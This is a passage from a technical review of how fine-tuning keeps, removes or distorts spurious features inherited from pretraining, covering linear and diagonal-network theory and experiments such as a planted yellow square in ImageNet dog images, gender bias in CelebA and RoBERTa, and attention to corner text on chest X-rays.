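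Such forgetting, which they treat as harmful, can help if the first dataset taught the model a spurious feature. But in high dimensions, the inputs in a small dataset span only a small part of the space. The span of 1,000 random inputs in 10,000 dimensions contains, on average, a tenth of a given direction's squared length, so training on them cannot change most of an inherited weight.

### Weight decay and early stopping

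Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. It shrinks even weights that receive no gradient from the fine-tuning data, but often slowly. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, such a weight loses about 1 percent of its inherited value in 10,000 steps and takes a million steps to fall to 37 percent of it.

Weight decay can also remove the benefits of pretraining. In the three-weight example, the new data constrain only the sum of the second and third weights, so weight decay shrinks the difference between them, 0.5 in favour of the core feature, along with the first weight. With a small λ and enough time, the model ends close to (0, 0.5, 0.5), the same result as training from scratch. This removes the inherited spurious feature but gives the new one twice the weight it would have without decay.

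Transformers behave similarly in some respects. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the omitted rules in the sequences they generated, and they dropped rules with a stronger statistical link to individual tokens sooner. But their ability to interpret the omitted rules in context lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps.

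Weight decay destroyed the unused representations after about 1/(ηλ) steps, unless they would have disappeared sooner without it. A strong enough penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights preserved them for the whole run. Neither penalty changed how quickly the networks stopped generating the deleted rules.

Even without weight decay, the unused representations eventually deteriorated. Luo and colleagues attribute this to random differences between batches, which make the weights drift. They base this on how the timing changed with the learning rate η. The time to lose a representation scaled with 1/η², as expected from accumulated noise, while the time to stop generating a rule scaled with 1/η. In a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, batch noise could not erase a weight component orthogonal to the training inputs, because every batch's gradient is a combination of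 those inputs.

Stopping early doesn't remove an orthogonal inherited feature either, because that feature's weight is the same at every step. Stopping early only limits the weight on the new spurious feature. In the three-weight example, the second weight exceeds the third by 0.5 throughout training, so the score with both spurious features reversed is zero no matter when training stops.

### The same geometry can damage good features

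In a network with more than one layer, fine-tuning can indirectly change the model's response to input directions that are absent from the new data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, using the model v·Bx, where the matrix B computes the features and v is the last layer. The gradient for B contains the training input as a factor, so fine-tuning leaves the features Bu unchanged for any direction u orthogonal to the new data. But the model's response to u is v·Bu, and v changes because it is also the last layer for the new data.

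A case with one learned feature shows the effect. Let the correct weights be (1, 1) and let pretraining have found the perfect feature B = (1, 1). All fine-tuning inputs lie along the first axis. Last-layer retraining finds v = 1, which is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning also changes the first entry of B, called b₁, while the second stays at 1. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant during training, and fitting the data requires v·b₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives:

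| Last-layer weight at the start | Final response to the first axis | Final response to the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.82 |

All three models fit the training data, but only the one that starts with the correct last layer is right on the second axis. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and to avoid it they recommend retraining the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network. If the second axis held an inherited spurious feature instead, the same method would preserve that feature at full strength.

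Kumar and colleagues proved that, when the pretrained features are good enough, a model fine-tuned from a random or zero last layer has a positive error outside the span of the training data at every moment of training, so stopping early cannot avoid the problem. The proof assumes squared error, very small training steps, more input dimensions than the training data span, and pretrained features that are neither entirely inside nor entirely outside that span. Retraining the last layer first gives zero error on shifted data if the pretrained features are perfect, but Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper bound on the error for imperfect ones.

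Their experiments covered ten shifts, such as from sketches to photographs and from satellite images of North America to those of Africa and Europe. Average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Training distribution | Shifted distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last layer first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

With the stopping point and learning rate chosen using the shifted test data, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for last-layer retraining. Full fine-tuning did better on two of the ten shifts, both of which closely resembled the training data.

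The measured feature changes only partly support the theory. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of images from the training distribution by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. In the linear model, the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data would not move, but real images from the two distributions clearly share many directions. Retraining the last layer before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001.

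*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) uses Dominoes images to test reliance on a known spurious feature, which these shifts do not test. Fully fine-tuned models were especially prone to relying on the simple, spurious feature. When that feature matched the label in at least 99 percent of the training images, models with only the last layer retrained relied on it least. With weaker correlations, moderate distortion of the pretrained features helped, provided the last layer had a suitable starting point.

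### Learning a new feature without losing the old ones

Last-layer retraining cannot add a feature that the representation lacks. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), Boursier and Flammarion studied how fine-tuning can learn such a feature. In their model, the correct answer is the sum of m + 1 ReLU units applied to Gaussian inputs. Pretraining has found m of them exactly. The network has to learn the missing one with an extra unit, whose weight vector starts out small and points in a random direction.

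Their method, two-timescale fine-tuning, trains the last layer much faster than the hidden layer. In the limit they analyse, the last layer is always the best fit for the current hidden units. Each hidden unit's weight vector then keeps a constant length and changes direction at a rate inversely proportional to its squared length. If the pretrained units have length 1 and the spare unit has length 0.01, it turns about 10,000 times faster than they do for the same gradient. The spare unit can therefore learn the new feature before the pretrained units have turned noticeably.

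They proved that the spare unit converges to the missing feature under these conditions:

- The m + 1 correct features are orthogonal and have length 1.
- There are enough pretrained features, and the input dimension d is at least a constant times m².
- The number of fine-tuning examples is at least a constant times d.

Training can get stuck, but the condition on d makes it likely that the spare unit starts in a direction from which it can reach the missing feature. The number of examples needed does not grow with m, whereas learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m·d examples. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies a related advantage in networks where pretraining changes which solutions gradient descent tends to reach.

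Boursier and Flammarion found that retraining the last layer first only delays distortion. While a feature is missing, the best last layer compensates by giving the old features too much weight. With 20 old features and a spare unit orthogonal to all the correct features, it gives each old feature a weight of about 1.04 instead of 1. Full fine-tuning then changes the old features as it corrects these weights. Kumar and colleagues reached a different result because they assumed that the pretrained features were already sufficient for the new task.

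In an experiment with 20 old features, 500 dimensions and 4,000 examples, the correct features were random rather than exactly orthogonal. Retraining the last layer before the rest of the network worked well initially, but test error later rose, and the old features ended up about as distorted as under full fine-tuning. Two-timescale fine-tuning and a penalty on moving the hidden weights away from their pretrained values both caused almost no distortion and led to much lower test error, but they needed many more passes through the data.

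Results in other settings favour retraining the last layer first. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), where separate users adapt a shared model to their own data, this approach consistently beat the other fine-tuning methods tested and significantly reduced distortion. The supporting theory again uses a two-layer linear network, which cannot represent the kind of nonlinear feature that Boursier and Flammarion's network has to learn.

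Their analysis does not cover inherited spurious features, because every old feature in it remains useful for the new task. If an old feature were useless but still varied in the new data, the last layer, which trains quickly, could learn to ignore it. If the feature were absent from the new data, its hidden unit would not affect the training loss, so fitting the last layer would not require removing it.

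## Experiments on inherited spurious features

Whether a fine-tuned network inherits a spurious feature depends mainly on how many layers fine-tuning changes and whether the feature appears in the new data. In the best-known tests of this, Salman and colleagues (2022) planted a yellow square in ImageNet's dog pictures.

### A yellow square on the dogs

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, of which 118 are dogs. Salman and colleagues added the square to a fraction of the dog pictures, left the labels unchanged, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. For comparison, they trained a second ResNet-18 on the unaltered pictures. They then adapted both networks to datasets without the square, ranging in size from about 2,000 training pictures of flowers to about 76,000 of food.

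The experiment measures the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified test images that the network gets wrong once the square is added. If a network classifies 900 images correctly and gets 180 of those wrong with the square, the rate is 20 percent. The square can cause errors in any network because it hides part of the image, so the sign of inheritance is a higher rate in the network pretrained on images with the square than in one pretrained without it.

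That network did have a higher rate across the new datasets. The difference was larger when only the last layer was retrained than when the whole network was fine-tuned. Salman and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by adding the square to random images from every class of the new data:

| What fine-tuning changed | Square absent from the new data | Square added at random to the new data |
|---|---|---|
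| Last layer only | Inherited | Partly inherited |
| Whole network | Inherited, but less strongly | Removed |

The result for full fine-tuning may be specific to ResNet-18. In repeat experiments with other architectures, using CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as the new dataset, last-layer retraining again preserved the effect of the square. After full fine-tuning, though, every other architecture tested seemed more resistant to the square than ResNet-18.

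Adding the square to more dog pictures made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but the fine-tuned network's sensitivity showed no clear trend. The effect carried over even when only a small fraction of the pictures had the square.

### People, gender and fences

Salman and colleagues ran similar tests with natural features instead of the artificial yellow square. In the first, they pretrained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They chose the photographs so that dogs always appeared with people and cats did not. They then fine-tuned the network on 485 photographs of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people. The network remained highly sensitive to people, whether fine-tuning changed only the last layer or the whole network.

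In the second test, the network had to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA. The biased pretraining set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. A comparison set had 2,500 from each of these four groups. After fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures of women, half of them old, the network pretrained on the biased set still tended to label men "old".

Even after men were added to the fine-tuning data to give each of the four groups 2,500 pictures, the network with biased pretraining was more sensitive to gender than the one without. This also held after full fine-tuning, which had been enough to remove sensitivity to the yellow square. Balanced data and full fine-tuning therefore do not always remove an inherited bias.

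In the third test, Salman and colleagues used networks pretrained on unmodified ImageNet. Such networks associate a chain-like pattern with the class "chainlink fence" and a round yellow shape with "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 has neither class. When they laid the fence pattern over every CIFAR-10 test image, the predictions of networks fine-tuned from ImageNet shifted heavily towards particular classes, while those of networks trained from scratch stayed almost evenly spread. The yellow shape had a similar effect, and they found the same contrast on several other datasets, including datasets of birds and of indoor and outdoor scenes.

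*Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (Yang, Huang and Wei, 2023) gives an example from bird classification. When Yang and colleagues blurred everything in a photograph except the bird's head and tail, a network trained from scratch, a pretrained network with a retrained last layer and a fully fine-tuned network all identified the bird correctly. When they also revealed a patch showing a bird feeder, the two pretrained networks misidentified the bird. They attribute this to another ImageNet bird class whose images often contain feeders. For 3.08 percent of the test images, the network trained from scratch was right and the fine-tuned one was wrong. That figure includes errors of every kind, so the share due to inherited spurious features could be much smaller.

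### How well the span argument fits

The span argument is that gradient descent leaves a linear model's weights unchanged in directions absent from the new data. It predicts that a model will keep relying on the square when the new data lack it. Under the same argument, full fine-tuning can remove that reliance when the square appears at random. The cat and dog experiment roughly matches the argument's assumptions. Its 970 fine-tuning images span at most 0.64 percent of the 150,528 input dimensions, and weight decay would have shrunk an unused weight by less than 0.1 percent over the whole run, too little to matter.

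However, the argument does not explain the results of last-layer retraining. Salman and colleagues replaced the last layer with a random one, so that layer had no inherited weights to preserve. A ResNet-18 representation also has only 512 features, fewer than the training images in any of these datasets, so the new data could in principle constrain the layer's weights on all of them. The inherited spurious features must therefore be in the representation itself.

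This can happen, for example, when a representation has a single learned feature. Suppose the feature's value is c + s, where c is a core property equal to the new label, +1 or −1, and s is the feature's response to the square. If the square is absent from the new data, s is 0 and the new last layer gives the feature a weight of 1. If s is instead +1 or −1 at random, the weight that minimises squared error is 0.5. This halves the contributions of both c and s, so the square still affects the prediction as much as the core property does. Full fine-tuning can reduce the feature's response to the square without reducing its response to c.

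The argument also does not predict the result on how often the square appeared. If fine-tuning left the weight on the square unchanged, a network more sensitive to the square before fine-tuning should also be more sensitive to it afterwards.

CIFAR-10 is a less clear case. It has 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each, so a linear model on the pixels would probably have no unconstrained directions. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which leaves many directions unconstrained in parameter space, but the span argument applies to ResNet-18 only if it behaves almost linearly throughout fine-tuning.

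### When the new data contain the feature

Wang and Russakovsky studied a feature present in both rounds of training. They pretrained one network to recognise gender in CelebA and three comparison networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men.

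Networks pretrained on gender were more biased than all three comparison networks for four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Inheritance was stronger when the attribute was closely correlated with gender in the new data, and when it was harder to learn than gender.

With more fine-tuning data, the choice of pretrained network mattered less. It stopped mattering after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The composition of the data also mattered. In one case, changing the gender correlation in the fine-tuning set from 20 to 30 percent cut the bias almost in half while keeping the accuracy gained from pretraining.

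These results fit the linear theory, in which a feature's inherited weight decays if the feature varies independently of the label in the new data. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. Freezing can explain why the square survived last-layer retraining on balanced data, but not why gender bias survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. The gender bias may have survived because the age task was the same in both rounds of training. A pretrained feature that mixed age and gender would already have predicted age fairly well, leaving smaller errors for fine-tuning to correct.

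### Language models and the fine-tuning data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the one about the yellow square. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on two tasks: predicting a person's occupation from an online biography and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They compared biases in the pretrained model, such as how strongly it linked "she" with "nurse", with differences in the fine-tuned classifier's error rates.

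Adding noise to the pretrained model's word embeddings, applying a method for removing bias from them, or skipping pretraining altogether hardly changed the pattern of bias across the 28 occupations. The patterns with and without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93. At every strength of the bias-removal method, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

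A regression then compared the two possible sources of bias:

| Task | Change in the pretrained model | Associated change after fine-tuning | Change in the fine-tuning data | Associated change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.3 reduction in the pronoun gap (log scale) | 0.5% in the ratio of correct-recognition rates | 10% more "she" biographies in an occupation | 6.5% in the same ratio |
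| Toxic comments | 0.1 more negative sentiment towards a group | 3.7% more false positives | 10% more toxic mentions of the group | 6.3% more false positives |

The sizes of the changes are somewhat arbitrary, so the rows do not give an exact ratio between the effects of the two sources. The fine-tuning data clearly mattered more than the other source for occupations, but the difference was smaller for toxic comments.

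The two sets of findings are compatible because the experiments differ in what the fine-tuning data contained. Biographies and Wikipedia comments include the same social patterns as the pretraining text, so a classifier can learn them during fine-tuning whether or not it learned them in pretraining. The yellow square was only in the pretraining data, so any extra sensitivity to it must have come from pretraining.

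In a test closer to the one with the square, Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of certain identity terms, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning comments. The resulting biases had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones when the model was pretrained, but only 0.09 when it wasn't. The pretrained model kept its associations with words it never saw during fine-tuning, as expected from the span argument.

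The same argument explains another of their results less well. Equalising the number of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation barely changed the bias. The pronouns had already been removed from the text, so the classifier must have used other words associated with gender. Steed and colleagues point out that equal counts do not change how the remaining sentences describe men and women. The features the model used may therefore have remained unbalanced.

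In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer systems that combine images and text inherit social bias. They took ten versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The versions had similar accuracy but different levels of social bias. They connected each to the same language model and trained only the connecting layers, first to describe images and then to answer questions about them. None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after this training was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

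This is weak evidence against inheritance, because with ten models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the frozen language model forced the versions towards the same representation. The average similarity between versions did rise from 0.940 to 0.994 during training, but an average over all images could hide a difference in how the models respond to one feature.

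### Corner text on chest X-rays

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines a single attention head before and after fine-tuning. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention heads determine how much information each patch contributes to later calculations. In a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, one head often concentrated on text in the corner of chest X-rays, such as hospital labels. Muhumuza and Kalenzi counted an image as "spurious" if this head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre.

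| | Spurious images out of 200 | Spurious rate | Average ratio of corner to centre attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 123 | 61.5% | 35.6 |
| Last two layers fine-tuned | 122 | 61.0% | 34.8 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 125 | 62.5% | 29.2 |

The head comes before the last two layers, so fine-tuning only those layers cannot affect its attention, and the middle row therefore does not test whether fine-tuning removes the behaviour. The small difference from the first row must have another cause, such as a difference in how the images were processed. Full fine-tuning could have changed the head. The average ratio fell, but 121 of the 123 spurious images remained spurious.

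The rate measures where one head attends, not how often the classifier is wrong. Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the same head in a classifier that others had fine-tuned on X-rays. This changed the predictions for 4.9 percent of the spurious images and 5.2 percent of the rest. When they disabled three heads, the figures were 9.8 and 11.7 percent. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. But the results are equally consistent with the classifier not using the corner text at all.

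No clear prediction follows from the span argument here, because the text was present during fine-tuning. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the text also still predicted the diagnosis, so there was no pressure during fine-tuning to remove the model's reliance on it. They used only 200 images, and for comparison they propose fine-tuning on X-rays with the text removed.

### Which layers are responsible

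Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether a spurious feature introduced by the fine-tuning data is confined to one layer, in which case retraining that layer would be enough to remove it. They divided ImageNet-pretrained networks into six blocks, trained some blocks on data with a spurious correlation and the others on data without it, and measured error on test images without the correlation. No single block accounted for the correlation's whole effect on error.

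A small transformer fine-tuned on Waterbirds had an error of 2.0 percent with clean data and 19.9 percent with data in which nearly every background matched the bird. Training the last layer on clean data and all earlier layers on the biased data gave an error of about 7.6 percent, according to the reported figures. Across the datasets and architectures tested with correlations this strong, a clean last layer avoided 67 to 88 percent of the error added by biased data. This agrees with previous successes of last-layer retraining, but the earlier layers account for the rest of the added error.

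The reverse combination, with earlier layers trained on clean data and a last layer trained on biased data, did even better, with almost no added error on Waterbirds. Networks learned a digit stamped in the corner of a picture in fairly early or middle blocks, but learned gender in CelebA mostly in the block just before the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore doubt that one rule about which layers to freeze will work for every dataset and architecture.

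Making a classifier robust does not necessarily protect later classifiers trained on its representation. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a network on CelebA with Group DRO and reached 86.3 percent worst-group accuracy. When they froze its representation and trained a new last layer on the original biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7 percent, close to the 40.0 percent of a network with ordinary training. A separate linear classifier could still predict gender from the representation with 92.5 percent accuracy.

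Deng and colleagues also added a penalty that pulled the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour closer together. The penalty raised the new last layer's worst-group accuracy to 64.1 percent and lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from the representations to 72.2 percent. A feature can therefore remain available to later classifiers even when the current one barely relies on it.

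The pretrained representation can also influence which new spurious feature a classifier learns. Suppose two features always agree with the label in the fine-tuning data and move the representation by vectors u and v. A simple linear classifier, or probe, that compares inputs with the two class averages has weights proportional to u + v. When the features conflict, its score is (u + v)·(u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖², so it predicts the class indicated by the feature that moves the representation further. If the lengths are 2 and 1, the score is 3 in favour of the first feature.

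In 2026 experiments on a small language model, this rule described probes well but fine-tuned classifiers less well. Fine-tuning gave some features, such as a single inserted string, much more influence than their effect on the pretrained representation would suggest. A probe may therefore not show which feature a fully fine-tuned classifier will use.

The pretrained representation can still affect a model's answers after fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examined the errors of language models fine-tuned on new relations derived from ones in their pretraining data. In 21.5 percent of the errors, the wrong answer was among the three that a linear probe of the pretrained model ranked highest, compared with 8.8 percent when the answers were shuffled. The relations studied were not spurious features.

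## What fine-tuning keeps when it can reshape features

A linear model on fixed features can only change how much weight each feature gets. Real networks also change the features during fine-tuning. The diagonal linear network is the simplest model that does both. It predicts β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d from d input coordinates, where each coefficient is the product of two trained weights, β_i = u_i v_i. The weight u_i sets how strongly the network represents coordinate i, and v_i sets how strongly the output depends on that representation.

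In work on this network, a "spurious" coordinate is one whose correct coefficient in the new task is zero. This is a weak sense of the word, because the coordinate is merely irrelevant, like the photographer's position in the cow pictures, and has no misleading correlation with the label. The network can still put weight on it, either because pretraining did so or because the coordinate happens to fit the labels in a small sample.

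### Why old features learn faster

Let g_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to β_i. Gradient descent changes u_i in proportion to v_i·g_i, and v_i in proportion to u_i·g_i. With very small steps, β_i therefore changes at the rate −(u_i² + v_i²)g_i, so if two coordinates have the same gradient, the one with larger weights changes faster.

The difference u_i² − v_i² stays constant during training. If it equals 2μ, the coefficient β_i changes at a rate of 2√(β_i² + μ²) times the size of the gradient. With μ = 0.001 and equal gradients, a coefficient of 0.5 changes about 500 times as fast as a coefficient of zero.

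Suppose the gradient pushes a coefficient upwards with a constant strength of 1. The table shows how long the coefficient takes to reach 1:

| Starting coefficient | Time, μ = 0.001 | Time, μ = 0.000001 | Time ÷ ½log(1/μ), as μ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0 | 3.80 | 7.25 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 7.25 | 14.16 | 2 |

A coefficient that has to change sign is slow because it must pass through zero, where both of its weights are small.

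### What each kind of feature costs

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, showed that the values 0, 1 and 2 in the last column also describe where fine-tuning ends. They start from pretrained coefficients β⁰, train both layers, and let μ approach zero while β⁰ stays fixed. Call a coordinate old if its pretrained coefficient is non-zero, and new otherwise. When many sets of coefficients fit the new data exactly, training leads to the set with the smallest total penalty, where

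- a new coordinate costs |β_i|
- an old coordinate costs |β_i| − sign(β⁰_i)·β_i.

A coefficient of 3 on a new coordinate therefore has a penalty of 3. On an old coordinate, the penalty is 0 if the pretrained coefficient was positive and 6 if it was negative. A coefficient of zero on an old coordinate also has no penalty, so the penalty neither preserves old coordinates nor removes them. The size of the pretrained coefficient matters only through a much smaller correction, which decides between solutions with equal penalties.

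The earlier example with three weights shows the effect. The pretrained weights are 0.5 on the old spurious feature, 0.5 on the core feature and 0 on the new spurious feature. Every new input is (0, y, y), with the features in the same order.

| Model | Weights after fine-tuning | Score × label with both spurious features reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear model | (0.5, 0.75, 0.25) | 0 |
| Diagonal network, small μ | (0.5, 1, 0) | 0.5 |

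Both models keep the first weight, but the diagonal network puts no weight on the new spurious feature, because the core feature is old and can fit the labels without penalty.

The same preference does harm when the old feature is spurious. Suppose pretraining gave a spurious feature a weight of 0.5 and the core feature a weight of 0, and both features equal the label in the new data. A plain linear model ends with weights of 0.75 on the spurious feature and 0.25 on the core one. The diagonal network ends with 1 and 0, so it never learns the core feature. The theorems of Declèves and colleagues don't cover this case because they assume independent Gaussian input coordinates.

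### How many examples fine-tuning needs

Without label noise, the number of examples that fine-tuning needs depends on four quantities:

- d is the number of input coordinates.
- s is the number of coordinates relevant to the new task.
- m is the number of relevant coordinates that the network still has to learn, because pretraining either missed them or gave them the wrong sign.
- f₀ is the number of old coordinates that are irrelevant to the new task.

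Declèves and colleagues proved that fine-tuning recovers the correct coefficients with high probability if the number of examples is at least a constant times s + f₀ + m·log d, plus a term for the allowed probability of failure. The factor log d comes from searching for a relevant coordinate among all d. Relevant coordinates that pretraining found with the correct sign don't require this search.

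For d = 10,000 and s = 20, the formula without its constant gives:

| Starting point | m | f₀ | s + f₀ + m·log d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 20 | 0 | 204 |
| 15 relevant coordinates, 10 irrelevant | 5 | 10 | 76 |
| The same, but 5 of the 15 have the wrong sign | 10 | 10 | 122 |
| 15 relevant coordinates, 200 irrelevant | 5 | 200 | 266 |

These figures are useful for comparing the rows but are not actual sample sizes. They also come from a sufficient condition, so the last row does not prove that pretraining with many irrelevant features is worse than no pretraining.

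In this noiseless setting, fine-tuning also removes the irrelevant old coordinates. The data cause this, since the penalty does not discourage keeping them. In the second row, the relevant and old coordinates together number 30, and more than 30 exact, independent equations allow only one solution on those coordinates, with zeros at the irrelevant ones.

### Noise and early stopping

With noisy labels, a network that fits the training data exactly also fits the noise, using many irrelevant coordinates. Declèves and colleagues therefore studied whether training can find all the relevant coordinates before it adds irrelevant ones.

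As μ approaches zero, training becomes a series of jumps. Each coordinate has a running total q_i, which changes at the rate −g_i. Its coefficient can be positive only when q_i = 1 and negative only when q_i = −1. A new coordinate starts at q_i = 0, and an old one starts at 1 or −1, according to its pretrained sign. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The network fits the old coordinates by least squares without reversing any of their signs. This sets the relevant coefficients with the wrong sign to zero.
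2. The coefficients stay fixed while the running totals change.
3. When another total reaches 1 or −1, the network refits with that coordinate included, and the process repeats. A refit can also drop a coordinate.

A missing relevant coordinate has to move a distance of 1, and one with the wrong sign has to move 2. A new irrelevant coordinate also has to move 1, but usually moves much more slowly. Suppose five relevant coordinates with coefficients of 1 are missing, there are 500 examples, and label noise is negligible. In the units of the analysis, each missing coordinate has a gradient of about 1, while the largest gradient among 10,000 irrelevant coordinates is about 0.4. The missing coordinates cover the full distance by a time of about 1, when the fastest irrelevant one has covered less than half of it.

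They proved that, with enough examples, all the relevant coordinates enter before any new irrelevant one. The proof requires the non-zero correct coefficients to be of similar size and the noise not to be too large. It also adds m² + m·f₀ to the sample-size formula, which raises the second row of the table from 76 to 151. They suspect a sharper proof could remove these terms.

In practice, nobody knows when the last relevant coordinate has entered. The stopping rule compares the gradient of the next new coordinate with the largest value an irrelevant coordinate's gradient would plausibly reach by chance. Training stops if the gradient is below that threshold. To set the threshold, the user needs an upper bound on m + f₀.

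In one simulation with 32 coordinates, pretraining supplied two of the six relevant ones, and fine-tuning added the other four before any irrelevant ones. The next candidate was irrelevant, and its gradient of 0.0068 was below the threshold of 0.0138, so training stopped with exactly the six relevant coordinates. In another simulation, with 300 coordinates of which 40 were relevant, training continued past the point of lowest test loss, which came after 33 jumps. By the end of the run, test loss was more than 2,000 times higher and the network was using 297 coordinates.

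All of this assumes infinitely small training steps. *Mind the Drift* (2026) describes two further effects of large learning rates in diagonal networks. One can weaken the preference for using few coordinates, and the other can add to that effect or offset it.

### Why irrelevant old features can stay

The guarantee for noisy labels covers only new irrelevant coordinates. Old ones can stay because their running totals start at 1 or −1, already at the threshold for inclusion. Even after a refit drops one, a small gradient may be enough to bring it back.

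A simplified case shows why more data does not solve this. Suppose the columns of the input matrix are orthogonal. Label noise then gives each irrelevant coordinate a least-squares coefficient with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√n, where σ measures the label noise and n is the number of examples. The network keeps this coefficient if it has the pretrained sign, which happens half of the time, and otherwise sets it to zero. On average, it keeps five of ten irrelevant old coordinates. With 100 times as many examples, their coefficients would be a tenth of the size, but the network would still keep an average of five.

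These coefficients are no larger than the noise, so they do little harm when there is plenty of data. The yellow square in Salman and colleagues' experiments was different because nothing in the new data limited its effect.

The weighted Lasso, a standard statistical method that Declèves and colleagues use as a benchmark, does remove irrelevant old coordinates. It minimises half the squared error plus

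λ·(sum of |β_i| over new coordinates) + (λ/α)·(sum of |β_i| over old coordinates),

where α is at least 1. Old coordinates are cheaper than new ones but never free. In the orthogonal case, the method moves every old coefficient towards zero by λ/α and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

With 25 old coordinates, 9,975 new ones and an allowed failure probability of 5 percent, their recommended α is 1.34, so an old coordinate is penalized about 75 percent as heavily as a new one. If the unspecified constant in their formula is at least 1, the threshold λ/α is at least 2.8 standard deviations of the noise in a coefficient. Noise alone exceeds 2.8 standard deviations about one time in 200.

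The weighted Lasso also does not use pretrained signs, so wrong signs do not affect it. But it needs extra examples to search for relevant coordinates, even those that pretraining found. For those, the extra number grows logarithmically with the number of old coordinates and does not depend on d. Neither method needs fewer examples in every case. In simulations with 20 relevant coordinates and no irrelevant old ones, fine-tuning with the stopping rule usually succeeded when few relevant coordinates were missing. Its success rate fell sharply as more were missing, while the weighted Lasso's fell more gradually.

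Ordinary weight decay would also penalise old coordinates. The smallest value of u² + v² that produces a coefficient β is 2|β|, so penalising the squared weights amounts to a Lasso penalty that applies equally to old and new coordinates.

### Starting again from zero

Fine-tuning often begins with a new last layer, which discards the network's old predictions but keeps its representation. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies a diagonal network with a similar reset. Each coefficient is the difference between a positive and a negative pathway, and each pathway is a product of two weights. After pretraining, the researchers give the two pathways equal weights, so every coefficient starts at zero. Pretraining then affects fine-tuning only through the first-layer weights, which are larger for the features pretraining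 used.

They chose this reset deliberately. Without it, the network would favour coefficients with the same signs as in pretraining, which would obscure the effect of sharing features between tasks. The reset changes the result in several ways:

| | Predictor kept (Declèves and colleagues) | Predictor reset (Anguita and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Old feature with its pretrained sign | Costs nothing | Has a cost, usually lower than for a new feature |
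| Old feature with the opposite sign | Costs 2\|β\| | Costs the same as with the pretrained sign |
| Size of the pretrained coefficient | Only decides ties | A larger one can make the feature cheaper |
| Old feature absent from the new data | Keeps its coefficient | Has a coefficient of zero |

In the three-weight example, resetting the predictor would remove the inherited spurious feature. The final weights would be close to (0, 1, 0) if the weights before pretraining were small and similar in size across the two layers.

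Results from diagonal networks on removing features are probably too optimistic for image networks. When Salman and colleagues replaced the last layer of an image network, the yellow square still affected predictions, probably because some learned features mixed it with core properties. A diagonal network cannot mix them in this way because it has a separate pair of weights for each coordinate.

### Four regimes

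Anguita and colleagues found that how fine-tuning treats old features depends on the overall and relative scale of the initial weights before pretraining. The overall scale measures the size of the weights in both layers. The relative scale runs from −1, where the last layer's weights dominate, to 1, where the first layer's do. The weights given to the new last layer also matter.

The paper calls training "rich" when it favours a few features and "lazy" when it spreads weight over many. In the table, case I has no overlap with pretraining in the limit, and case II has the most. The numbers come from the paper's penalty formula, with the new last-layer weights set to zero and all coefficients set to 1, including the old feature's pretrained coefficient.

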